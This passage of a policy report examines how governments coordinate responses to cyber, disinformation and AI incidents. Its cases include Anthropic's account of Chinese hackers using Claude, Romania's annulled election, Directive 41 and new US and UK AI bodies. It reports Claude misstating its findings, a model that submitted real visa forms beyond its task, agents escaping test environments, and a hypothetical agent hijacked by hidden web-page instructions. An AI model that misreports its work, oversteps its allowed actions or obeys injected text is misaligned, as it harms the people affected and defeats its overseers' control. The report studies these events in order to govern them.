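Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. They used mostly ordinary open-source security software and no fundamentally new techniques, and the main change was that a small group could attempt more.

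Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out that Anthropic's report did not explain how it had identified the hackers. Graham gave three reasons at the hearing: Anthropic had technical evidence from the hidden network the hackers used to reach Claude, the targets matched those China was known to pursue, and the operators kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks and national holidays.

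The working hours suggest where the operators were, but people at a private company in China would keep the same hours. The choice of targets is better evidence of a state's interest. The hidden network could be the strongest evidence, but Graham did not describe it in enough detail for outsiders to judge. Anthropic also used the case to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. That doesn't make its conclusion wrong, but it makes independent confirmation more valuable.

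Less is known about what governments did. Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted "relevant authorities", which it did not name. It told the public on 13 November. The next day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was not familiar with the report but condemned "accusations made without evidence".

In a letter of 2 December, US senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) asked the National Cyber Director when Anthropic had told the government, which agencies were responding, and whether the hackers had targeted any federal agencies or contractors. At the hearing two weeks later, a congressman asked Graham how much the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see of such incidents, and he said he didn't know. Another wanted to thank whichever part of the department had worked with Anthropic, but Graham could not name one. He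 studies what models can do and may not deal with the department himself, so it may have helped without his knowing. By the time of the hearing, the United States had announced no charges or sanctions over the campaign.

Some politicians had already claimed more than the evidence showed. Representative Seth Magaziner told the hearing that China had launched the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country". Graham's written statement described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Some of those companies may have been American, but the senators were still waiting to learn whether the hackers had attacked the US government.

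Anthropic chose to ban the accounts. Leaving them open might have revealed more about the hackers and their employer, but the hackers would have kept using Claude to attack real organisations. A company can make that choice before any intelligence agency has a chance to object. No agency is publicly known to have objected in this case.

### Romania's annulled presidential election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had declared no campaign spending, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election. The second round was due on 8 December, so Romanian institutions had less than two weeks to decide how to respond to a suspected foreign campaign.

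On 28 November intelligence services presented their findings to the Supreme Council of National Defence, a body of senior officials that the president chairs. The council publicly alleged cyberattacks and manipulation of TikTok, but the findings remained secret. According to the timeline *EU Election Interference in Romania*, the state's Special Telecommunications Service reported that it had blocked the cyberattacks and that they had not affected the integrity of the vote. The remaining concerns were how the campaign had reached voters and who had paid for it.

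| Institution | What it knew | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence services | Suspicious accounts, payments and signs of a foreign state's involvement | Brief the president and the council |
| Electoral authority | Georgescu had declared no spending | Check campaign finances and organise the next round |
| Telecoms regulator, ANCOM | Nineteen civil society groups had asked it on 26 November to act against TikTok | Coordinate enforcement of EU platform law in Romania |
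| Media regulator, CNA | Public concern about TikTok's role | Regulate broadcasters and refer concerns to the European Commission |
| European Commission | The same groups' complaint and requests from Romania | Demand data from TikTok, investigate and impose fines |
| Constitutional Court | The secret findings only after the president published them | Confirm or annul the election |

ANCOM had the closest formal connection to the platform, but EU law gives the Commission the main power to punish the largest platforms for mishandling risks to elections. The Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data on 5 December and opened a formal investigation on 17 December. It could not have settled the case before the second round, and it had no power over the election itself.

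On 2 December the Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result, and the electoral authority began preparing for the second. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence findings, which referred to the "interference of a [foreign] state actor" (Verfassungsblog, 2024). Prosecutors then opened an investigation. On 6 December the court unanimously annulled the whole election, while Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round.

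The findings had existed for at least six days before the president published them. In that time the court approved a result that it would overturn the same week. Simina Tănăsescu, the head of the court, later said that it could not have established the violation of voters' rights earlier and that other institutions were responsible for how the campaign was run, according to Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections*. The government may have kept the findings secret to protect sources, but the delay left the public and the institutions running the election little time to examine them.

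The evidence against Russia was weaker than many headlines suggested. Jersey Evening Post (2024) reported that the documents alleged a Russian campaign involving thousands of social media accounts. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), a sceptical opinion piece, said they contained no indication of foreign funding. It listed the specific findings as 100 paid influencer accounts, 797 older accounts, a Telegram group of 1,088 users and $381,000 in payments to influencers. The influencers' hashtags didn't name Georgescu.

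This is a serious objection to blaming Russia on the basis of those documents, but a weaker one to the annulment, because the court also relied on breaches of electoral law, unequal treatment of candidates and problems with campaign finance, according to Radio Moldova's *Romania's Constitutional Court cancels 2024 presidential election*. Unlike Britain's foreign interference offence, none of these requires proof that a foreign state was involved. People who accept the same facts can still disagree about whether these grounds justified cancelling an election.

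There was even less evidence about AI. The court's ruling mentioned the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, but the main published findings concerned accounts, influencers and money. They did not establish how much of the content AI had produced or whether it had changed any votes. TikTok uses a form of AI to recommend videos, but it does so for every campaign on the platform.

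Later findings complicated this account but did not settle it. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that tax officials had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, then in government. The party acknowledged paying for a campaign but denied that it was meant to promote Georgescu. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan won in May 2025. That September prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order after the annulment. He denies the allegation, and the charges don't establish who was behind the TikTok campaign.

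### Military, intelligence and police powers in the United States

American officials often refer to their powers by the title of the US Code that contains them. Title 10 covers the armed forces, Title 50 covers much of intelligence and national security, and Title 18 covers federal crimes. In a case like Anthropic's, officials might want a warrant to search American accounts, surveillance of the hackers' network abroad and an operation to disrupt it. No agency could do all of this under one set of powers, although the FBI has both police and domestic intelligence roles.

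Two agencies can face different rules, and answer to different congressional committees, for almost the same action. If the CIA secretly disabled a foreign server as a covert action, the president would have to approve it in a written finding and inform the congressional intelligence committees. If Cyber Command did so in a sensitive military operation, the Secretary of Defense would generally have to notify the defence committees within 48 hours.

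Separating intelligence agencies and the military from law enforcement protects people inside the United States. Intelligence agencies can collect information abroad on much weaker suspicion than police need for a search at home. If prosecutors could freely use those powers, they could avoid the courts whenever a case had a foreign connection. Keeping soldiers out of ordinary policing also means a suspected hacker in Texas faces a judge rather than a military commander.

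The main drawbacks are slower responses, as with the domestic servers in the SolarWinds attack, and limits on the use of evidence. An intelligence agency may know who the attacker is but be unable to say so in court without revealing an informant. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 helps by letting judges approve summaries of secret evidence or substitutes for it. If a defendant can't get a fair trial with a summary, prosecutors may have to drop a charge or find other evidence.

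Merging the powers would remove some of these delays, but also the safeguards. Agreements on sharing evidence and on whose operation takes priority would keep the safeguards. Such agreements would have been enough to settle the dispute over the Saudi forum, for example, because the military and the CIA already had the powers they wanted to use.

### Does AI make attackers harder to identify?

Besides language mistakes, AI can remove other clues that investigators rely on. A system that runs through the night hides its operators' time zone. Graham's evidence about lunch breaks depended on people regularly directing the attacks. Hackers who need to make only one decision a day will leave less of a pattern.

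Hackers may also run AI where no outside company can watch it. International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) reported Google's finding that this helps intruders stay hidden. Lee's *Dark models* (2026) argued that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish.

A commercial model makes attackers easier to identify because its developer can keep records of accounts and instructions. Graham told Congress that Anthropic caught the hackers because they had to use an American company's systems. That advantage disappears when hackers can use a good model that anyone can download.

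In December 2026, for example, US officials told the New York Times that hackers linked to China had probably used an AI tool called Artex to break into American government systems. These included the FBI's National Crime Information Center (a database that police use across the country) and an unclassified intelligence system used by the CIA. A Chinese engineer had released Artex that summer to help organisations test their own security, according to *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Artex is open source, so its Chinese origin is poor evidence about who used it.

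Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reported that the officials were nevertheless "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China had entered the intelligence system. They may have had good evidence from other sources, so the use of an open tool did not necessarily prevent attribution. But officials' account in a newspaper is weaker than a formal accusation, and the public can't check it. Two of the agencies best placed to identify the attacker were also among the victims.

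AI leaves less time to respond. In Anthropic's example, Claude needed at most four hours to find a weakness, break in and explore the network. Anthropic took up to about two weeks to notice the campaign, and in that time a single agent working nonstop at that rate could attempt 84 such break-ins. Defenders were often too slow even before attacks like this. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, told the same hearing that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices at the edge of their networks. Attackers could begin exploiting known flaws on a large scale in a median of five days.

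Most of that pressure falls on detection and repair, which don't require anyone to name a state. Prosecutors can bring charges years later. Quick attribution matters more when leaders must decide whether to retaliate during an attack, or whether a vote should go ahead. Romania faced the second decision, but the electoral calendar set the deadline, which would have been the same if nobody had used AI.

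## Naming a lead agency

Governments can address gaps between agencies by naming a lead agency to coordinate the response to a given kind of incident. They choose a lead in four main ways: by the type of emergency, by the kind of work needed, by the department that normally handles the subject, or by putting someone from the president's or prime minister's office in charge. Whichever method they use, the lead can seldom give orders to other agencies.

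| Lead chosen by | Who decides | What the lead can order | If the incident changes character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Ministers, in a crisis plan | Its own staff | Officials must reclassify the incident, and the lead may change |
| Function | A law or directive that assigns each kind of work | Its own staff, plus whatever its own statutes allow | Each lead keeps its job, but some jobs become more important |
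| Department | A standing rule, with the centre of government settling doubtful cases | Its own staff and the bodies it funds or regulates | The centre may move the lead to another department |
| Head of government's office | The president or prime minister | Whatever ministers will do on the leader's authority | The same people stay in charge, if they are still paying attention |

The invented case of the fake energy minister would have a different lead agency under each method. A government with a hazard list, like Australia's, would probably first call it a cyber incident, because someone had hijacked an account. Two hours later, when drivers were queuing for petrol, it would also be a fuel emergency. Someone would have to notice this and propose a new lead, which the cyber officials already working on the case might be slow to do.

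Under leadership by function, the police would investigate the rented server, the cyber agency would recover the account, and the intelligence service would look into the foreign contractor. No agency would need to hand over the case when the queues formed. But none of these jobs includes telling the public that there was no rationing, so that could still go undone.

The energy ministry would lead if the job went to the department in charge of the subject. It talks to fuel companies every day and knows whether there is a shortage, but it was also the victim and has no hacking experts or detectives of its own. The prime minister's office could have held a call with everyone on Friday evening instead of Saturday morning, but only if someone had alerted it, and its duty staff may have been busy with something else.

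### Britain's lead government department rule

Under its lead government department rule, Britain mostly gives the lead to the department that handles the subject in ordinary times. That department plans for emergencies in its field and coordinates the national response. The Home Office leads after a terrorist attack, for example, and the transport department after a major rail accident. The Cabinet Office keeps the list of lead departments and settles doubtful cases. In practice the rule works much like a hazard list, since officials assign each risk to a department in advance.

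The lead can change during an emergency. In a flood, the environment department leads while the water is rising, and the department for local government takes over for the recovery. Other departments keep their own powers and budgets. If departments disagree, ministers settle the matter in COBR, the government's crisis committee. The lead department's minister or the prime minister usually chairs it.

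In May 2017 malicious software called WannaCry locked computers around the world and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The health department had a plan for such an attack but had never tested it locally. The National Audit Office, which audits the British government for Parliament, found that it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. Some local health organisations reported the attack to the police, and others to various bodies inside and outside the health service. It was clear which minister was accountable for the hospitals, but people at lower levels did not know whom to call.

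The rule also works poorly for emergencies that affect nearly every department. In July 2024 the public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic recommended abolishing it for such emergencies and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. The government gave the Cabinet Office a larger role but kept lead departments.

AI causes a similar difficulty on a smaller scale, because it is not a sector with its own department. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's records, the health department would know how to protect the patients. But the department would have no particular influence over the company that made the agent, and could not tell whether the same agent had also broken into a bank's systems.

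### Directive 41: three leads for one incident

The United States divides leadership of its response to cyber incidents by function under the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), known as PPD-41, which President Barack Obama signed on 26 July 2016. Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, said companies and citizens too often had to ask, "who do I call for help?", according to MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*.

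The directive defines a cyber incident much as Congress does, without requiring an attacker. An incident is significant if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Several related incidents can be significant together even if each is minor.

Agencies then do three kinds of work at the same time:

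| Work | Lead | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Justice Department, through the FBI and a joint investigative task force | Collect evidence, identify the attacker, find other victims, disrupt the operation |
| Asset response | Department of Homeland Security, through the centre that is now part of CISA | Help victims repair their systems, warn others with the same weakness |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, through its cyber threat centre | Build a picture of the threat, find gaps in knowledge, help weaken the adversary |

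A federal agency that is a victim also has to keep its services running and deal with its customers and staff. Private victims usually do this without government involvement.

This arrangement works well when an incident is not what it first seemed. If a suspected criminal turns out to be a foreign spy, the FBI keeps investigating and CISA keeps helping the victim. Obama put the FBI in charge of threat response because foreign states are often possible culprits in significant incidents. The first agency to learn of an incident must also quickly notify the others that need to know.

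For a significant incident, the three leads meet in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which other agencies, companies and foreign partners may join. Senior national security officials or the Cyber Response Group, a standing committee on cyber policy, can order a coordination group to be formed, and two agencies that regularly sit on that committee can request one. The government must form a coordination group if the incident affects critical infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic.

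The coordination group cannot command agencies, which keep "operational control over their respective agency assets" unless agency heads agree otherwise. A statute lets CISA order civilian federal agencies to fix their own networks, but that power does not extend to the FBI's investigations or to private companies.

In December 2020, the government formed a group with three lead agencies to coordinate its response to the SolarWinds attack. GAO later found that giving agencies and companies one place to talk had improved coordination, but that sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult. Naming three leads did not remove the legal and technical barriers between them.

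It is harder to say how much of the directive still applies. CISA (2025) was still updating the national plan for handling incidents under the directive when it released a draft, *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, for public comment. DiMolfetta reports in *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* that the White House then planned to re-examine the directive's lead agencies and coordination structures alongside a new cyber strategy. The strategy came out on 6 March 2026, according to *President Trump's Cyber Strategy and Executive Order Combating Cybercrime* (Archie, Boynton and colleagues, 2026), but it is unclear whether the re-examination changed the directive.

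Some of the arrangements for coordinating the response to cyber incidents have changed. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) made the president's cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, chair of the Cyber Response Group. President Trump's staff abolished that post in 2018, and in 2021 Congress created a National Cyber Director with similar duties. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to fold the cyber threat centre into other parts of her office. The division of work between the FBI and CISA is more durable because it rests on each agency's own legal powers. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a mid-2026 guide from an organisation that places technical experts in government, still described the FBI as the lead for investigating intrusions and CISA as the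 civilian government's network defender.

### Russian interference in the 2016 election

Four days before Obama signed the directive, WikiLeaks began publishing emails that Russian military hackers had stolen from the Democratic National Committee. The directive assigned lead agencies for cyber incidents, which plainly included the theft. It assigned none for another part of the Russian operation, the fake American accounts that a Russian company was running on social media, because they did not endanger any computers and so were not cyber incidents.

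The agencies did not follow the division of work neatly, even for the part it covered. Identifying the attacker is part of threat response, which the FBI leads. But the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence issued the government's 7 October statement blaming Russia for the email thefts. The FBI didn't sign it, reportedly because its director, James Comey, thought it was too close to the election.

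By then the White House was running the response. A small circle of senior officials discussed what to do and restricted who could see the intelligence. In a bipartisan report in February 2020, the Senate Intelligence Committee called this secrecy understandable but found that it had limited the government's ability to respond. The committee also found that the administration had treated the cyber and geopolitical sides of the campaign as separate issues, which may have kept officials from seeing the whole threat. Obama warned Vladimir Putin in person in September, but the main public penalties came seven weeks after the vote, when the administration imposed sanctions and expelled 35 Russian officials.

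A lead agency responsible for both sides might have connected them sooner, but it is less clear that it would have changed the outcome. It would still have faced the other constraints the committee described, including a bitterly partisan campaign, slow attribution, and the fear that a public warning would itself damage confidence in the election. The president already had the authority to overrule every agency involved, so a lack of authority does not explain the hesitation.

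### Who leads against foreign disinformation?

Eight years later, the United States still had no obvious lead agency for the part of the problem the directive left out. GAO's *Foreign Disinformation* (2024) describes agencies dividing the work mostly by audience.

On paper there was a lead. Congress had told the State Department's Global Engagement Center to "direct, lead, synchronize, integrate, and coordinate" federal efforts against foreign propaganda. Its officials told GAO, however, that they concentrated on disinformation from abroad aimed at audiences abroad. For Americans as an audience, the work was spread out:

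- The Foreign Malign Influence Center, part of the intelligence director's office, was the main body for analysing intelligence on the subject.
- The Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office looked for people who posed as Americans online on behalf of foreign governments.
- CISA taught the public and election officials about disinformation but focused on protecting election infrastructure.

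Military commands worked on the problem as well, mostly in their own regions. US Cyber Command also disrupted hostile cyber activity that supported disinformation.

The agencies didn't entirely agree on definitions. Most used a common intelligence glossary, but CISA had its own definitions, and the glossary defined "foreign malign influence" differently from the influence centre's own statute. CISA also made no distinction between foreign and domestic falsehoods, because it was trying to make voters harder to fool regardless of the source.

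Officials in all three departments said they do not counter Americans who create or spread disinformation. So if a Russian website invents a story and American users pick it up, the officials who understand its origin may have to stop countering it just as it reaches a large audience. That limit protects free speech, and naming a lead agency would not remove it, but a lead could still have taken responsibility for telling the public where the story came from.

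GAO noted that other recent reports had questioned whether the government had a clear lead. It promised a second report in 2025 on how well agencies shared information and coordinated, but in January 2026 GAO's website still listed that report as planned. By then the government had closed several of the offices described in the first report, so a new audit would have to start with a different set of agencies.

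### Coordinators without command

On 30 October 2025 Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a conference that "there has been no single coordinating authority" for cyber security, according to FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025). He added that it had not reached the level where leaders make strategic decisions, and that his office was drafting a national approach. Cairncross had an interest in saying this, as his office is an obvious candidate for the role. But he had a point, because Directive 41 named three leads and put none above the others.

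The National Cyber Director's office is not well equipped to fill the gap. Congress made the director responsible for coordinating cyber policy and planning the response to major attacks, but gave the director no power to direct another agency's investigations, military operations or intelligence work. Horizon put the office's staff at a few dozen.

An earlier coordinator had more leverage. In April 2007 the Director of National Intelligence told 20 agencies to each lend a senior executive to a cyber study group. Melissa Hathaway, who led the group, later described its work in the CIA's journal. In *Integrating the IC's Cyber Security Mission*, Hathaway (2024) writes that when the group briefed the heads of the intelligence agencies on how many American companies and networks foreign hackers had entered, it was as if they were hearing of the threat for the first time.

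The group became a task force that combined the agencies' cyber programmes in one budget request, and Congress approved nearly all the money. Every quarter the task force reported to the president on progress, legal obstacles, and agencies that had failed to spend their funds. The coordinator could recommend moving an agency's money elsewhere, and so was hard for agencies to ignore.

The task force still had trouble getting agencies to cooperate. They were reluctant to share information about their most valuable sources, and most would not send their best people. The head of a joint team could rarely write those people's performance reviews or recommend them for a raise, so joining one could hurt their careers. In 2015 the intelligence director, James Clapper, disbanded the task force. Its replacement was the cyber threat centre, which Obama made the lead for intelligence support a year later.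 Hathaway complains that the centre only analysed threats and that agencies went back to working within their own remits.

She is defending something she built, and she offers no measure of whether attacks did less damage while it existed. But the mechanism is plausible, because a coordinator who can't command other agencies can still influence them through money and access to the president.

### The American arrangements for AI in 2026

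The United States created two coordinating bodies for AI in 2026, and neither resembles Directive 41. In his order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software weaknesses, in consultation with Cairncross, the NSA and CISA. In July the White House (2026) launched it as GOLD EAGLE and said the clearinghouse used the government's existing powers and resources.

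AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can fix them. GOLD EAGLE gathers reports of these flaws, verifies them, and decides which repairs should come first. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) explains that AI developers and companies that run essential services can voluntarily take part to avoid duplicating one another's searches.

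The Treasury has long looked after the security of banks, but Horizon thought few observers would have predicted its role in AI six months earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and had pressed for faster action ever since. An energetic minister can get a new body started quickly, although the department's interest may fade when the minister leaves. The Treasury's task under the order is at least narrow and fairly clear, and it does not include investigating an AI agent that has already broken into something.

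The Super Intelligence Force has a much broader task. Trump announced it on 4 October, CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. (He had recently told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The Force coordinates the government's dealings with those companies, as well as with consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators. It has four leaders:

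- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief
- Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office

The four officials named to lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force answer to him and his chief of staff. The Force has no budget and no authority from Congress (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

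Its first case came within days. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised.

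This case did not fit the existing categories well. The model used a public form in the ordinary way, so it is doubtful that it endangered a computer system. No foreign power was involved, and probably no crime. The Force did not need to settle these questions before responding. It told AI companies to report and fix such behaviour immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility".

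It is less certain what they could do about it. At the Force's first formal meeting, on 15 October, its members adopted a charter that gave them 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. They commissioned a report on AI risks and put Michael in charge of a system for companies to report incidents. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

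The Force can use the powers of its members' own agencies. Ferguson's FTC was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, over agents that escaped their test environments. Because one of the Force's leaders can demand documents, an AI company has good reason to respond to the Force, but also to have a lawyer check its answer first, which may make early warnings slower and less frank.

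The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that Michael threatened to use export controls and other tools against companies that would not work with the government. The threat is somewhat credible because the Commerce Department used export controls in June to restrict foreign access to a particular model. But Commerce runs those controls, and none of the Force's four leaders works there, so Michael would have to persuade Commerce or the president to act.

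### A proposed lead for the AI industry

In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a more conventional solution. The government would declare AI a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the existing 16, and make CISA the lead agency for cyber threats to it. The sector would include AI models, data centres and specialised chips. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, told Johnson (2026) in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that CISA already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that spread between industries.

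Matt Hayden, a former senior homeland security official, expected that at least the most advanced AI models would eventually count as critical infrastructure. He also predicted that any attempt to name a federal lead for AI security would set off a bureaucratic turf war. CISA would be in a weak position. Horizon reported that it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

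The proposal also addresses only harm to AI companies, not harm they cause. A sector's lead agency helps protect the companies in it, which would be useful if a foreign state tried to steal a model or attack a data centre. But when an AI company's own model breaks into someone else's network, an agency that depends on the company's goodwill may find it hard to press for answers.

On 16 October, NSA, CISA and NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, issued guidance for AI companies that distinguishes control incidents from cyber incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. Actions directed by an attacker count as instructed. Hoefer explained that the AI is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer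 system or information is the target of a cyber incident. A single event can be both a control incident and a cyber incident.

It may take time to find out which kind of incident has occurred. Suppose an AI agent doing research for a customer starts copying files from a hospital. The developer treats this as a control incident and looks for a fault in the model's training. Three days later, its engineers find that a web page the agent had read contained hidden instructions from a hacker. The incident was an attack, and the FBI has lost three days it could have spent looking for the hacker while the engineers examined the model. Directive 41's practice of working on several fronts at once would suit such cases well, but the directive names no agency to lead the questioning of the developer when there is no attacker to find.

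### Three bodies in Britain

On 12 October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the culture department (DCMS), the cyber agency NCSC and the AI Security Institute would work together to "develop robust ways" of responding to and containing AI agent incidents. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) noted that many of the details were still undecided.

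The choice of bodies makes sense because the NCSC knows how to handle an intrusion, the institute knows how advanced models behave, and DCMS is responsible for much of the relevant policy. However, they answer to different ministers. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, for which the Foreign Secretary is responsible, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, will lead a separate programme on defending the country against cyberattacks, including those that use AI.

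The announcement named no lead agency. The three bodies can write a plan together without one, but they would need one if an AI agent escaped control. The Cabinet Office could settle who leads by adding AI agent incidents to its list under the lead government department rule. The NCSC would be the natural choice for the first hours because it already has people on call. It might be a worse choice later, when the main question is whether to let the developer keep running the model.

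The government also plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Whoever leads could then rely on a legal duty that binds companies, which the American Force lacks.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Authority over others | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 41's three leads | Presidential directive, plus each agency's own statutes | Coordination; CISA can order civilian agencies to secure their networks | The agencies' own |
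| National Cyber Director | Act of Congress | Coordinates policy but can't direct operations | A few dozen staff |
| GOLD EAGLE | Executive order | None; companies volunteer | Existing resources |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president's announcement and a charter | The president's backing and its members' own powers | No budget |
| CISA as lead for an AI sector | Proposal only | Would coordinate protection of the sector | CISA has lost about a third of its staff |
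| Britain's three-body plan | Ministerial announcement; legislation planned | No lead named | None announced |

### When the lead sees only its own kind of problem

Naming a lead agency saves time mainly at the start, when victims and other agencies would otherwise have to work out whom to call. It also makes failures easier to investigate. If nobody warned the public, a parliamentary committee can ask the lead why, and the lead can't reply that it thought another agency would do it. GAO could not hold anyone responsible in this way for American policy on disinformation, because several agencies could each truthfully say they had done their part.

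The main risk is that the lead agency treats every incident as the kind it knows best. When OpenAI told Australia about its agent, a cyber security team received the email and, as such teams do, checked the weakness and fixed it. In 2016, American officials had cyber experts working on the hacking and Russia experts working on Putin. Neither case proves a different lead would have done better, but in both, people did competent work on only one part of the problem.

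In the United States, AI could make the current choice of lead agencies outdated. Horizon points out that these agencies have that role because of AI's sudden effect on hacking. If an AI system helped someone make a dangerous virus, health and biosecurity officials would have to take over much of the work. A cyber agency in charge might focus on how the culprit got access to the model when the urgent task was to find out who had been infected.

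Leadership by function is the best protection against this, because several kinds of expert are involved from the first day, but it leaves no one to speak for the whole response. The head of government's office can do that and settle disputes between agencies. But it is small, it changes with each election, and in 2016 political concerns there slowed the response. For AI incidents, a reasonable combination would keep the separate leads for investigation and repair, add one for dealing with the developer, and have the head of government's office only bring everyone together and choose who speaks to the public. The agencies would still need enough people to do the work, and CISA, for one, has been losing staff.

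## Permanent joint bodies for hybrid threats

A lead agency coordinates people who work for other agencies, usually for one incident at a time. Governments can also create a permanent joint body, which brings together staff, information or powers from several agencies before an incident begins. Its staff already know one another when an incident occurs, and they may notice that several minor events belong to one campaign. However, the body needs money and political support even in years with few incidents, and some incidents can still fall outside its remit.

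### Analysis, staff, operations and legal powers

Joint bodies differ mainly in what they pool, although many pool more than one thing.

| What the body pools | Example | What it can do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | The European Union's Hybrid Fusion Cell | Combine reports from many countries and warn officials |
| Staff | The FBI's former Foreign Influence Task Force | Put specialists from several divisions on one case |
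| Operations | Britain's NCSC | Help victims, trace attackers and issue technical warnings |
| Legal powers | None of the bodies described below | Search, compel and punish under one authority |

The FBI's task force could seek warrants only because the FBI had that power. A body with every agency's powers would act quickly, but it would lack the safeguards that come from keeping those powers separate. Most joint bodies therefore gather information and then have to persuade others to act on it.

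### Britain and Sweden, with Ukraine and the Czech Republic for contrast

The British government set up the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in 2016 by merging several teams, including GCHQ's information security arm and the national computer emergency team. A case can start with a victim's online report or with GCHQ's own intelligence. Staff place it in one of six categories, from an attack on one person to a national emergency. The NCSC then handles the technical work while the police investigate, and in the worst cases ministers meet in COBR, the government's crisis committee.

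In the year to August 2025 the NCSC handled 429 incidents and classed 204 of them as nationally significant, up from 89 the year before. These figures measure the NCSC's workload, but not how much damage it prevented.

British MPs used the NCSC as a model for their proposed disinformation centre, but disinformation differs from hacking in two ways that matter here. A company that hackers have locked out of its computers knows it is a victim and usually wants help, while someone who believes a false story doesn't feel like a victim and may resent being helped. A disinformation centre would also have to rule on what is true, which the NCSC doesn't need to do to repair a network.

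Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency is closer to what the MPs had in mind. It opened in January 2022 with about 45 staff and answers to the defence ministry. "Psychological defence" is a Cold War term for a population's ability to resist hostile propaganda. The agency deals only with foreign campaigns and can't remove posts. When its analysts or another authority notice suspicious claims, the agency judges whether a foreign actor is involved and briefs the government and the authority under attack. That authority then usually responds in its own name. The agency also trains officials and journalists.

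In 2023, after people burned copies of the Quran in Sweden, the agency and a government minister warned that Russian-backed actors were falsely portraying the Swedish state as a supporter of the burnings. Sweden still raised its terrorism threat level that August. But the burnings were real and would have caused anger without Russian help, so the episode is weak evidence of whether the agency's work succeeded.

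Ukraine opened two centres in March 2021, one under its National Security and Defence Council and one under the culture ministry. They rebut Russian falsehoods publicly, often within hours, which suits a country at war. In July 2022 the council's centre published a list of foreigners it accused of promoting Russian narratives. The list included the American senator Rand Paul and Tulsi Gabbard, who later became US Director of National Intelligence. Naming American politicians for their opinions was a considerable risk for a government that depends on American aid.

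The Czech Republic put its centre inside the interior ministry in January 2017, with a staff of about 20. It monitored threats to internal security, including false claims online, and published corrections, but it had no police powers and could not remove content. A unit like this is quick to set up, but other ministries have little reason to follow its advice.

### How France's VIGINUM works

France publishes unusually detailed information about VIGINUM, its agency for foreign digital interference. The government created it by decree in July 2021 and placed it under the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister. VIGINUM had 56 staff at the end of 2024, including eight data scientists and engineers in its own laboratory, according to its *Rapport d'activité* (2025). The national cyber agency, which belongs to the same secretariat, had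 696 staff, according to SGDSN's *Rapport d'activité 2024*. The secretariat's planned budget for 2026, which covers both agencies and a classified communications service, was €318 million.

VIGINUM looks for operations that meet four conditions:

1. The content is plainly inaccurate or misleading.
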